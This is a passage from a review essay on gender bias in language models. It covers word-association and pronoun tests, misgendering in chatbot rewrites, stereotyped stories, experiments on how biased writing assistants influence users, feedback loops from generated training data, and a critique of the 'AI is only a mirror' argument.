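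Some of the links are surely accidental. GPT-2 associated coronavirus less with transgender and nonbinary people than with men, though its training data ends in 2017, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The link to mental illness has a more obvious source, since the main American psychiatric manual listed "gender identity disorder" until 2013, and a lot of writing about transgender people concerns diagnosis. Hafner and colleagues didn't compare the associations with medical statistics or with the training text, so the experiment can't show whether the models reflected or amplified patterns in either.

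The newest models in the study have training data from 2023, and the researchers tested them without post-training. Even within a single model, word probabilities are a poor guide to the text it generates. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted three sets of test items about people with known pronouns to run each item in two ways. One compared the probabilities of different pronouns in a gap, and the other let the model continue the text. Across six models, the two results conflicted 20.2 percent of the time.

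Agreement in four cases out of five could be due to chance, since two unrelated tests that each found the right pronoun 90 percent of the time would agree in 82 percent of cases. On one of the three sets, the correlation between the two results was at most 0.18 for every model and pronoun, and it was often close to zero.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about assistants with post-training. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a version of Bai and colleagues' word test. The models showed no bias when asked openly, but they tended to pair "transgender" with negative words, particularly about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

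The researchers then had each model choose which of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender, should get an appointment. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave more of the mental health, HIV and other sexual health appointments to the transgender patient. Most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology, though that comparison is fair only if both patients have the relevant organs. When Hirsch and colleagues gave both patients symptoms of equal urgency, the preferences weakened but didn't disappear. Newer models therefore also associate transgender people with mental illness, although they might show this less if they could answer "either".

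### Rewriting a message

People often ask chatbots to improve their writing, which may indicate a person's gender or leave it open. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 640 English texts for testing what happens to gender when chatbots revise such writing. A hundred native speakers wrote the texts, mostly in the style of emails and messages. The texts average only 66 words, though the paper calls them long-form. Each is about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

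Kotek and colleagues distinguish *gendering*, assigning a gender that the original text left open, from *misgendering*, changing the gender it gave. In April 2025 they had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text in their collection twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier. They also intend the collection to be used for summaries, but did not test any.

When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5 percent of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced a gendered one, following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns without a stereotype, "he" was more common than "she", which is consistent with the male default. GPT-4o, which left most talking animals without a gender, gendered people much more readily. When a message referred to a Mrs. Thompson as "they"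 throughout, GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation.

Gendering was most common with titles and family terms, but the counting method may explain part of this. If a message about Mrs. Thompson contains no pronoun and the rewrite adds "she", the researchers' rule seems to count that as gendering, although "Mrs." already indicates a woman. Rates were lower for occupations. Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have focused on jobs because the usual tests do.

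A few rewrites made gender less specific. Gemini replaced "he" with neutral words in messages about a male florist, a male hairdresser and a male graphic designer. The researchers never saw this happen to someone whose gender fitted the stereotype for their job. The neutral wording therefore hid the gender of the people who would have made the text less stereotypical. Singular "they" also caused mistakes, as when a neighbour called Mr. Jackson became "the Jacksons".

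Other errors involved couples. In one message, Eli Thompson cooks dinner "for the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". The model could make the same error with a man announcing his engagement to another man. It's unclear how often this happens, because these errors belong to a category outside the main measurements that made up only 2.2 percent of the data. The study also didn't compare GPT-4o with human rewriters, and a hurried journalist might well call a social worker "she" without checking.

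### Stories about sexual and gender minorities

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 respondents and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2 model) how society views women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. The respondents rated heterosexual people high on both warmth and competence, and nonbinary people low on both. They rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave broadly similar ratings, while Gemini tended to rate a group high on one quality and low on the other.

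These ratings describe stereotypes without necessarily endorsing them, because the question was about society's views. The researchers also asked for keywords, and GPT-3.5's were much more flattering than the respondents'. The table lists the most frequent words for three of the groups.

| Group | Human respondents | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |
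| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood |
| Heterosexual people | normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative | traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest |

The word "reproduce" in the title therefore describes GPT-3.5's ratings better than it describes the model's keywords. The kinder keywords can still be stereotypes. Expecting every nonbinary person to be courageous and progressive is a pleasant generalisation, but for some nonbinary people it may be just as inaccurate as an insulting one.

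Ostrow and Lopez then asked the models for stories and descriptions, 50 for each group. Texts about women often featured kindness and love, and those about men featured knowledge, courage and adventure. Nonbinary, bisexual and lesbian characters frequently faced hardship. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and a village condemned a bisexual character as a threat to its morals.

The researchers had no human stories to compare these with, so it's unclear whether the models exaggerated the amount of suffering in human fiction. The prompts may also have contributed to the suffering. A request for a story about a bisexual character makes bisexuality sound like the subject, and because stories need trouble, the model may make bisexuality the source of it. A better test would mention in passing that a baker is bisexual and ask for a story about a stolen oven.

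### Is it bias to connect gender words with sex?

Some of this research shows bias only if a model shouldn't connect "woman" with female bodies. The philosopher Alex Byrne argues in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that "woman" means adult human female. He notes that dictionaries define it that way, and argues that English would be expected to have a word for adult human females and "woman" is the only real candidate. He adds that if the sexes exchanged social roles, the females would still be the women. On this view, a model that expects "a woman" after "The person who has a uterus is" has learned what the word means, and a larger model has learned it better.

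Robin Dembroff replies in *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2021) that Byrne's arguments rest on faulty assumptions and don't rule out a social meaning of "woman". In *Trans Women and the Meaning of "Woman"* (2013), Talia Mae Bettcher had already argued that trans communities use the word in a way that makes trans women clear examples of women. If both uses exist, a dictionary definition can't show that either is a mistake, and the existence of the trans-inclusive use doesn't make the other prejudiced. The dispute matters outside philosophy because, for instance, government rules on ideological neutrality in AI depend on what counts as neutral.

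Some computing researchers have built the biological view into their methods without arguing for it. When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed stereotypes from word embeddings, they kept as appropriate the analogy that pairs "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer. Devinney and colleagues object that this excludes people whose pronouns and organs don't match in the expected way. They also quote papers that call the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless or nonsensical, and point out that trans men do give birth. They are right that the sentence has meaning, however "woman" is defined, because even someone who considers it false has to understand it first.

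A second defence of the models is statistical and does not depend on how "woman" is defined. Suppose that trans men are men, and that 5 in every 1,000 adults with a uterus are trans men or nonbinary. A model with perfectly accurate probabilities would still rank "a woman" first every time. So even for someone who rejects Byrne's view, it is not evidence of bias that no model ranked another term first. To establish bias by this standard, Hafner and colleagues would have to show that the models gave the other terms probabilities lower than the true rates.

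Statistics help much less when a text is about a particular person. Devinney and colleagues quote a paper that proposes keeping the link between beards and men because it would be useful for recommending products. They reply that beards are common among men but don't establish anyone's gender, and that women with facial hair, among others, would get the wrong recommendations.

The links between nonbinary people and mental illness don't depend on this dispute, because no definition of "woman" implies that a nonbinary person is ill. Higher rates of depression in some groups could support a weaker link, but they would not justify favouring a transgender patient for a mental health appointment over another patient with equally urgent symptoms, as in the experiment by Hirsch and colleagues. The stories of hardship raise the same concern on either view, particularly those about lesbians and bisexual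 people, whose role in a story doesn't depend on how one defines a woman.

Some changes in the rewritten messages are more open to dispute than others. Someone who thinks that pronouns should follow sex might regard "she" for Mrs. Thompson as a correction, although the request was only to change the style. The change to Eli Thompson, who has a husband, is simpler to judge. Men can have husbands on any theory of gender, and a request for a journalistic style was no reason to turn Eli into a woman.

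## Reinforcement: effects on readers, writers and later text

A stereotyped story reinforces a gender norm only if someone believes it, repeats it or acts on it. Evidence of reinforcement therefore has to come from people who read generated text or write with its help, and from later models that learn from it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a researcher scores how closely a person's beliefs, writing or behaviour conform to a norm. Y(text) is the person's score after reading a text, and Y(other) is the score the same person would have had in some other situation. The effect of the text is

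Y(text) − Y(other)

and the text reinforces the norm if the difference is positive. Since nobody can both read and not read the same story, researchers randomly assign people to groups and compare the averages.

Whether a chatbot's story reinforces a gender norm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a girl rates how strongly she expects an engineer to be a man, from 0 to 10. She would answer 5 if she read nothing, 6 after a chatbot's story, and 7 after the old picture book her father would have read to her instead. The chatbot's story reinforces the norm compared with no story and weakens it compared with the picture book. The second comparison should matter more to her father, since he is going to read her something anyway.

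Comparing people before and after exposure to generated text can also mislead, because norms change for other reasons. Suppose that without chatbots, the share of people in a town who expect an engineer to be a man would fall from 80 to 70 percent in ten years. If generated stories keep it at 80 percent, they have reinforced the norm by 10 points, although nobody has become more traditional. Repeating the old pattern without exaggeration for ten years might be enough to do this. An exaggerated story might have no effect on a reader who argues with it or is already sure that engineers are men.

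### Predictive text and career essays

In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2026), Baumler and Daumé tested whether a biased phone keyboard changes the stories people write. Their keyboard could suggest up to three next words, as ordinary phones do. The analysis covers 2,865 short stories that 414 people wrote from given openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday." Seventy-four of the people wrote without suggestions. For the other 340, the researchers prompted a Llama 2 model to suggest either stereotyped or counter-stereotyped words, varying this from story to story. For example, the keyboard might suggest "he" for the doctor to one person and "she" to another.

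The table shows how many stereotyped characters people wrote for every counter-stereotyped one. The stereotyped character is a man in the first three rows and a spouse of the other gender in the last two.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
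| Joe's future spouse | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's future spouse | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

The stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference in any row compared with no suggestions. The ratio of men to women among presidents more than doubles, but a ratio is unstable when one of the counts is very small. For example, 44 men and 3 women give a ratio of 14.7, and 103 men and 3 women give 34.3. When people writing without suggestions indicated a president's gender, they already made the president a man about 94 percent of the time, so the suggestions could not raise that share much. The group without suggestions was also small, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

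Counter-stereotyped suggestions significantly changed the stories in every case except the one about Joe, but stereotyped characters still outnumbered counter-stereotyped ones. People resisted some of these suggestions and were less likely to accept a word that would make the detective's partner a woman than one that would make the partner a man.

Baumler and Daumé also estimated the effect of less extreme keyboards by drawing a straight line between the two extremes they measured. Women were 26.3 percent of American detectives in 2023. A keyboard that suggested women at that rate would lead to stories in which about 17.7 percent of the partners were women, compared with about 13 percent when people wrote without help. If the estimate is right, a keyboard that reflected the workforce would slightly weaken the stereotype, because the stories people write on their own have a smaller share of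 women than the workforce does.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students at a university in Dhaka write a career plan for an invented graduate. The graduate's biography had male and female versions that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, and the others had to consult a Llama 3.3 chatbot at least three times. The chatbot had a hidden instruction either to ignore gender stereotypes or to steer men and women towards stereotyped careers without mentioning it.

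The researchers counted a career as stereotyped if more than 60 percent of the Americans in it shared the graduate's gender. They also used a classifier to find the share of agentic sentences in each essay.

| Help with the essay | Stereotyped careers | Agentic sentences, male graduates | Agentic sentences, female graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 75% | 63% |
| Neutral chatbot | 39.0% | 68% | 64% |
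| Biased chatbot | 71.4% | 72% | 48% |

Students recommended stereotyped careers significantly more often after using the biased chatbot than after using the neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Most of the increase was in recommendations for women. Students recommended a mostly female occupation for 70 percent of the female graduates after using the biased chatbot and 15 percent after using the neutral one. They recommended a mostly male occupation for 74 percent and 62 percent of the male graduates, respectively. The difference between the neutral chatbot and no chatbot could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that a neutral chatbot reduces stereotyping.

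None of the students who used the biased chatbot reported noticing anything unusual. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the students copied the chatbot's suggestions. When the researchers had the chatbots write the essays by themselves, 74.0 percent of the biased chatbot's essays recommended a stereotyped career, compared with 35.1 percent of the neutral chatbot's. The students' figures were close to these, at 71.4 percent with the biased chatbot and 39.0 percent with the neutral one. The students were writing about a fictional person for bonus marks, and had little reason to question a plausible career. Those who used the biased chatbot wrote more stereotyped essays, but the researchers didn't measure what they believed afterwards.

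The paper also describes the keyboard study as showing that biased predictive text increased stereotyped content, but stereotyped suggestions had no significant effect in that study. The two studies' results are compatible because a chatbot can supply a whole career plan, and students working alone chose stereotyped careers only 45 percent of the time, so they could shift much further toward stereotypes than people writing about presidents could.

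In both experiments, the researchers introduced the bias themselves. This is a sensible way to test whether bias can pass from an assistant to a writer, but it doesn't show how much passes in ordinary use. The biased chatbot's essays had a gap of 1.9 standard deviations in agentic language between men and women. The gap was probably about a quarter of a standard deviation in the reference letters that Wan and colleagues got from ChatGPT without instructing it to be biased. The two kinds of text aren't strictly comparable, but the experimental bias was clearly large. Hossain and colleagues also cite a German study by Wambsganss and colleagues in which neither an ordinary writing assistant nor the students' texts showed measurable gender bias.

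### Judging candidates and strangers

Writing about someone might also change what the writer thinks of that person. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, gave 672 Americans two equally strong résumés for a financial analyst job, one from John and one from Jennifer. Participants then wrote an evaluation of each candidate with an autocomplete tool. Its suggestions were always neutral for John, but for Jennifer they were neutral, stereotyped ("social, friendly and approachable") or counter-stereotyped ("confident in financial analysis").

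The suggestions clearly affected the evaluations, and about 39 percent of the words about Jennifer came from suggestions that participants had accepted. Participants who received stereotyped suggestions also rated her warmer and friendlier but less technically skilled than the neutral group did. This is reinforcement on a small scale, since the suggestions led people to judge a woman more stereotypically. However, the effect may not extend to their opinions of other women.

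The effects on decisions were weaker. Participants chose to hire Jennifer about 40 percent of the time after stereotyped suggestions, 42 percent after neutral ones and 45 percent after counter-stereotyped ones, differences that could easily be chance. They also recommended salaries:

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Jennifer's salary | John's salary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
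| Stereotyped | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Counter-stereotyped | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

The salary gap was $628 smaller in the last row than in the first, but going by the published test statistics, a change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Liu and colleagues conclude that the counter-stereotyped suggestions eliminated the gap, because the difference in the last row is not statistically significant while the other two are. That comparison is misleading because it doesn't test whether the gap changed significantly between rows. The stereotyped suggestions didn't widen the gap. If anything, it was smaller than with neutral ones.

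The researchers also report signs of backlash, the penalty for breaking a prescriptive norm. About 57 percent of participants with counter-stereotyped suggestions expected to enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, compared with about 67 percent in the neutral group. But the tool's counter-stereotyped suggestions included criticisms, such as "takes charge too much" and "less approachable in group settings". Participants who had just written these about Jennifer, and could still see them on the screen, might expect to enjoy working with her less because of the criticisms, not because they objected to competent women. To test for backlash, researchers would need suggestions that present her as competent but not unfriendly.

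In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 782 people judged strangers' characters from their faces. Participants first judged alone, which showed how stereotyped each person's judgements were before any advice. They then judged new faces with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system.

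In the first two experiments, the researchers prepared the recommendations in advance and showed them by highlighting two of six traits on the screen. Recommending stereotyped traits made people's choices more stereotyped than when they chose alone. Recommending traits associated with the other gender reversed the pattern. In the remaining experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around traits the researchers had chosen, and the descriptions had similar effects.

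Allan and colleagues also conclude that reinforcing a stereotype works better than challenging it. In the second experiment, the difference between participants' choices for men and women was 46 percent as large as the difference in the recommendations when these were stereotyped, and 29 percent as large when they were counter-stereotyped. However, these figures describe participants' final choices, not how far the advice moved them. The two kinds of advice could have been equally powerful if participants already leaned toward the stereotype. For example, if participants started with a stereotyped difference 8.5 percent as large as the one in the recommendations, and either kind of advice moved them by 37.5 percentage points, stereotyped advice would take them to 46 percent and counter-stereotyped advice would take them to 29 percent in the other direction.

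The experiments show reinforcement within the task, but not whether it lasts, because nobody judged more faces afterwards without advice. Participants also had so little information that they may have followed the recommendations on a reasonable guess that the system knew something.

### What readers believe

Writing with a biased AI assistant can change people's opinions on subjects other than gender. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays with slanted autocomplete suggestions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that suggestions favouring standardised tests shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and reading the same arguments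 as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, which covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty, warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift.

These experiments make it more plausible that language models can affect beliefs about gender, but they measured only short-term changes and didn't involve gender. Many people have no firm view on standardised tests, but they have been learning about women and men since early childhood. Baumler and Daumé cite research suggesting that stereotypes are harder to change than ordinary opinions.

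*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments in which 2,774 American participants judged a chatbot's answer containing a stereotype about gender and mathematics. Politically conservative women found the stereotype more accurate and the chatbot more trustworthy when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect. A conference paper by Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women*, reports the effect in two experiments with 2,065 people.

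Comparing two ways of presenting a stereotype shows that a chatbot's manner can make some women more receptive, but not how much either chatbot changed their beliefs compared with no chatbot. The last experiment used a different stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe, and found an indirect effect on liberal women. The lifelike features were linked to perceptions of the chatbot that were in turn linked to belief in the stereotype. This is weaker evidence than a plain difference between the groups.

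A reader may also see a stereotype and then a reply that contradicts it. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,247 Americans to four groups, each of which read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. One group read only about neutral topics such as hiking. For the other three, five of the exchanges opened with a stereotype, such as a claim that women are bad at science. One of these three groups saw noncommittal replies to the stereotypes. The other two saw replies written by ChatGPT, which gave contrary facts in one group and pointed out in the other that the trait occurs in people of any gender.

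Afterwards, participants took an Implicit Association Test about gender, careers and family, and rated their agreement with five statements about women and men. Overall, neither measure differed significantly between the four groups. The replies therefore did little to reduce stereotyping, although readers on average rated their effectiveness at more than 60 out of 100. The unanswered stereotypes didn't measurably increase it either. Five short posts are very little compared with everything else a person reads about women and men, so this result can't rule out an effect from reading hundreds of stories.

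The factual replies were associated with lower implicit bias among people over 35 (p = 0.01) and higher implicit bias among younger women (p = 0.09). Kiritchenko and colleagues call both results significant, but the second doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and they compared many subgroups, which raises the chance of a false positive. A backlash among younger women is possible, but testing for it would require a separate experiment.

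The two measures of bias, implicit bias and agreement with stereotyped statements, were also almost completely unrelated. Women had more implicit bias than men but agreed less with the statements. A study that used only one measure could therefore reach a different conclusion about whom a text had influenced than a study that used only the other.

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more sceptical of a stereotype if they know that a machine produced it. The 122 participants, all Spanish speakers, read 20 biased statements about women and men from Google's autocomplete function, such as "Men suppress their feelings", mixed with 20 accurate ones by human writers. Telling participants that AI had generated some of the statements didn't significantly change how much they agreed with them.

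Participants agreed less with the biased statements than with the accurate ones. The accurate statements had a median rating of 4 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned. The biased statements had a median of 3, which means neither agreement nor disagreement. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing, but their results don't support this, since participants didn't know which statements came from which source. The study also didn't measure participants' beliefs before and after reading. It shows that a general label made little difference and that readers don't simply accept whatever they see.

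The experiments on writers are therefore more convincing than those on readers. An assistant's bias can carry over into what people write, at least when the bias is strong and they have some freedom in what to write. Lasting changes in belief are much less certain. All of these experiments tested adults, mostly in a single session, so they don't show how repeated exposure, such as through bedtime stories, affects children.

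### When generated text becomes training data

Generated text can also sustain a gender norm when later models learn from it. A student might post a career plan written by a model, or a company might publish a biography written by one, and developers might later collect both to train a new model. If the old model exaggerated a gender difference, the new one may learn the exaggeration and add its own. Butler argues that repetition sustains gender, and some of that repetition would then not require any person to believe in the norm.

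A simple model shows how large this effect might become. Let *a* be the share of new text that models generate, and let *d* be the skew that a model adds to whatever it learns. The skew of the whole supply of text, compared with human writing, is *s*. A model trained on that supply writes with a skew of *s* + *d*, while human text stays at zero. The next supply of text therefore has the skew

*s*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *a*) × 0 + *a*(*s* + *d*)

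The skew stops changing when *s*ₙₑₓₜ equals *s*, which gives

*s* = *ad* / (1 − *a*)

If models write 30 percent of new text and add a skew of 0.1, the result is 0.03 / 0.7, or about 0.04.

Suppose women are 80 percent of the nurses in human writing, and each model adds 10 percentage points to the share it has learned. The first model makes 90 percent of its nurses women. If model text makes up 30 percent of the mix and human writing the rest, the overall share rises to 83 percent. The next model, trained on that mix, makes 93 percent of its nurses women, and the overall share rises to 83.9 percent. Over further rounds, the overall share settles at about 84.3 percent and the models' share at about 94.3 percent. Most of the increase happens in the first round because the share in the human text stays at 80 percent, which limits how far the average can rise.

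The final skew depends heavily on *a*, the share of generated text. At *a* = 0.5, the final skew equals *d*. At *a* = 0.8, it would be four times *d*, which would require women's share of nurses to exceed 100 percent, so the mathematical model no longer makes sense. If language models learned only from generated text, the skew would grow by *d* in every round until it reached such a limit.

The formula also assumes that *a* and *d* stay constant, that each model learns from the new text in proportion to its amount, and that developers neither filter the text nor correct the skew in post-training. The assumption that *d* is constant is particularly doubtful, and *d* could even be negative. A model that put more women into engineering than its training text did would reduce the difference between nurses and engineers, and the same loop would then weaken the stereotype. Keeping older text in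 the training data slows the change, but the skew still eventually approaches the same level if new text keeps arriving in the same proportions.

The experiments with keyboards and chatbots give good reason to doubt the most important assumption, that human writing stays fixed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives an example unrelated to gender. People judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

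Suppose human writers adopt a fraction *c* of the skew in the text around them. The final skew becomes

*s* = *ad* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *c*))

With *c* = 0.5, the skew doubles from 0.043 to 0.086, and women would be about 88.6 percent of the nurses in the overall supply. If people reacted against the stereotype instead, *c* would be negative and the skew would shrink. The 33 percent in the experiment with faces is not an estimate of *c*, because changing an answer about a face is different from gradually changing how one writes about nurses. The existing experiments are not enough to work out the long-run effect.

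### Evidence from feedback experiments

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an early test, repeatedly trained an image-labelling model on data that included its own labels. In categories where women were 20 to 40 percent of the people shown, the model labelled fewer than 10 percent as women after 16 rounds. Feedback can evidently amplify a gender difference, though a model that labels images is very different from one that writes.

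In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran such a loop with text. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions, had it write new ones, trained it further on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version, each new biography kept the first 30 tokens of a human one, so roughly half of the text was generated. In the other, the model wrote the whole biography after seeing three human examples.

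After each round, the researchers gave the model human biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They measured how much its success differed between women and men in the same profession. There is a gap if, for instance, it recognises female nurses more reliably than male ones. The table also gives the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing yields about 25 percent.

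| Round | Gender gap, human openings kept | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies generated | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

The gap rose by almost half when the biographies kept their human-written openings. When the model wrote everything, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model's scores on the knowledge test were no better than guessing, and it had become worse at identifying professions in general, so the smaller gap was not a useful improvement.

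Proskurina and colleagues argue that the bias grows before the model's general abilities decline. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score hardly changed. But with human-written openings, the gap grew most in the fourth round, when the knowledge score had already fallen by a fifth. They also note that the model became better at predicting its training text. This is weak evidence that its abilities held up, because the text changed each round and a model's own writing is easier for it to predict.

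They also tried restarting from the same model each round, so that only the generated text carried over. With human openings, the gap rose to 17.51 in the first round and was 17.92 in the fifth, with no steady increase in between. The simple model predicts roughly this quick rise and plateau, although these results come from single runs of one small language model. The gap measures how well the language model classifies biographies, so it doesn't show whether the biographies the model wrote became more stereotyped.

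Feedback can occur without retraining, when a model's output becomes its next prompt. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, gave a small Gemma model 50 instructions, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had it produce five new texts from each. They fed the results back into the model in the same way for three generations. On a measure based on word embeddings, bias rose 36 percent, from 0.080 to 0.109, in a set that started with little bias, and fell about 26 percent in each of two sets that started with more.

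The researchers interpret this as movement towards the model's own natural level of bias, somewhere between 0.11 and 0.13. If they are right, *d* would be positive for text below this level and negative for text above it, and a loop could weaken a strong stereotype as well as strengthen a weak one. But the evidence is thin. The most biased set was still at 0.203 after three generations, and the lowest starting figure, 0.080, is only 4 of the 50 instructions. A second measure, a count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose by 71 and 24 percent in the two less biased sets and barely changed in the third.

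Neither of these text experiments added new human writing between rounds, whereas the internet gains more every day. Proskurina and colleagues cite research in which keeping enough human data prevented or limited the general decline of models trained on their own output. Their experiment did not test whether this would also limit the growth of gender bias. The effect would depend on how much of the new human writing had itself passed through a chatbot.

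## The argument that generated text only mirrors its training data

A common reply to complaints that chatbots write stereotyped stories is that they only repeat what people have written. ZME Science calls AI "a mirror reflecting back at us", because its biases come mostly from data and the data come from human actions and history. *Seeing Our Reflection in LLMs* gives the example of a request for a doctor that produces a white man in a lab coat, because white men have more access to such jobs. In Brooklyn College's *How People Influence Large Language Models* (2025), the technologist Swathi Dhamodaran says hiring algorithms are biased because most leaders are men, so the training data contain too few examples of successful women.

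A complete version of the argument has four premises:

1. A model's output follows the patterns of its training text.
2. The training text follows society.
3. Text that only copies a gender norm does not reinforce it.
4. An accurate copy is no fault of the model.

These writers accept something like the first two premises but don't use them to excuse the models. Dhamodaran is explaining what has gone wrong, and ZME Science expects AI to amplify whatever people feed it. Anyone who says "it's only a mirror" to end the discussion needs more than those two premises.

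| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The model adds no gender difference of its own | 1 |
| Its text gives an accurate picture of society | 1 and 2 |
| Its text doesn't reinforce gender norms | 1 and 3 |
| The model is not at fault | 1, 2 and 4 |

Even together, the four premises don't show that developers should leave a model unchanged, since people often have good reasons to change things that are nobody's fault. But the argument's conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, because a model that exaggerates its training text might still have no effect on its readers.

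### Between the training text and the output

Several things can make a model's output differ from its training text. A low sampling temperature makes likely words even more likely. Post-training roughly tripled the odds that OLMo 3 would write a female character, although the workers in its first-stage training examples were mostly men.

A model also has to generalise. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles argues that models draw inferences that are implied by human writing but not explicit in it, and so go well beyond their data. If a user asks for a story about the first lighthouse keeper on Mars, the model could extend what it has learned about lighthouse keepers, who are mostly men in older books, or about recent astronauts, or about the heroines of science fiction. Each choice follows some pattern in the training text but leads to a different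 character, so the text limits what the model is likely to write without fully determining it.

A defender can reply that post-training is also training, and that the finished model still reflects people because people write the examples and rate the answers. This is true, but it broadens the premise to cover anything a trained model could write. The broader premise also no longer connects to the second premise. A high rating for a story about a female engineer expresses the rater's preference and contains no information about how many engineers are women.

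The argument is stronger if it is limited to models without post-training, sampled at a temperature of 1. Pretraining teaches a model to match the probabilities in its training text, and in the image study by Seshadri and colleagues, most of the apparent exaggeration disappeared when the prompts resembled the training captions. The premise is probably close to the truth for such models, but hardly anyone uses them for everyday writing such as bedtime stories.

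### Text as a record of society

People write about what they find worth mentioning. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that murder is mentioned more often in text than exhaling, so a program that estimated how often things happen from how often they are mentioned would rate murder as more common. For the same reason, "male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse".

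The people who write are also an unrepresentative group. In an interview published as Gordon and Vallor (2024), *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares training data to the light that reaches a mirror. Light that falls outside the frame leaves no image, and the data overrepresent men, English speakers, the wealthy and the Global North. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and that about two-thirds of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. It also cites surveys in which women and girls made up 15 percent or less of Wikipedia's contributors. These figures describe writers, and men can write about women, so they give a reason to expect a skew in the text but don't measure it. Counts of characters are more direct evidence, and film and television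 have about three male characters for every female one.

Training data also includes old text, which can be wrong about the present even if it was accurate when written. Suppose a model learns from equal amounts of text from 1985, 2005 and 2025, in which women are 15, 30 and 45 percent of the doctors, matching the actual shares in those years. The average is 30 percent, 15 points below the actual share in 2025.

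Defenders of the argument can reply that society includes its films, its old books and what people choose to mention. If people remark on male nurses but not female ones, that is a real feature of their culture. This reply makes the training text an accurate record of what people write, but the argument can then no longer treat a model's stories as evidence of who does which job.

A more modest defence is that the errors are often small. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that gender associations in a word embedding matched the actual distribution of careers, and Kazemi and colleagues found that models answered direct questions about roles much as people in each country did. Text seems to preserve the usual order of jobs from most women to fewest, but it is a much poorer guide to the number of women and men and to what they are like.

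### Copying and repetition

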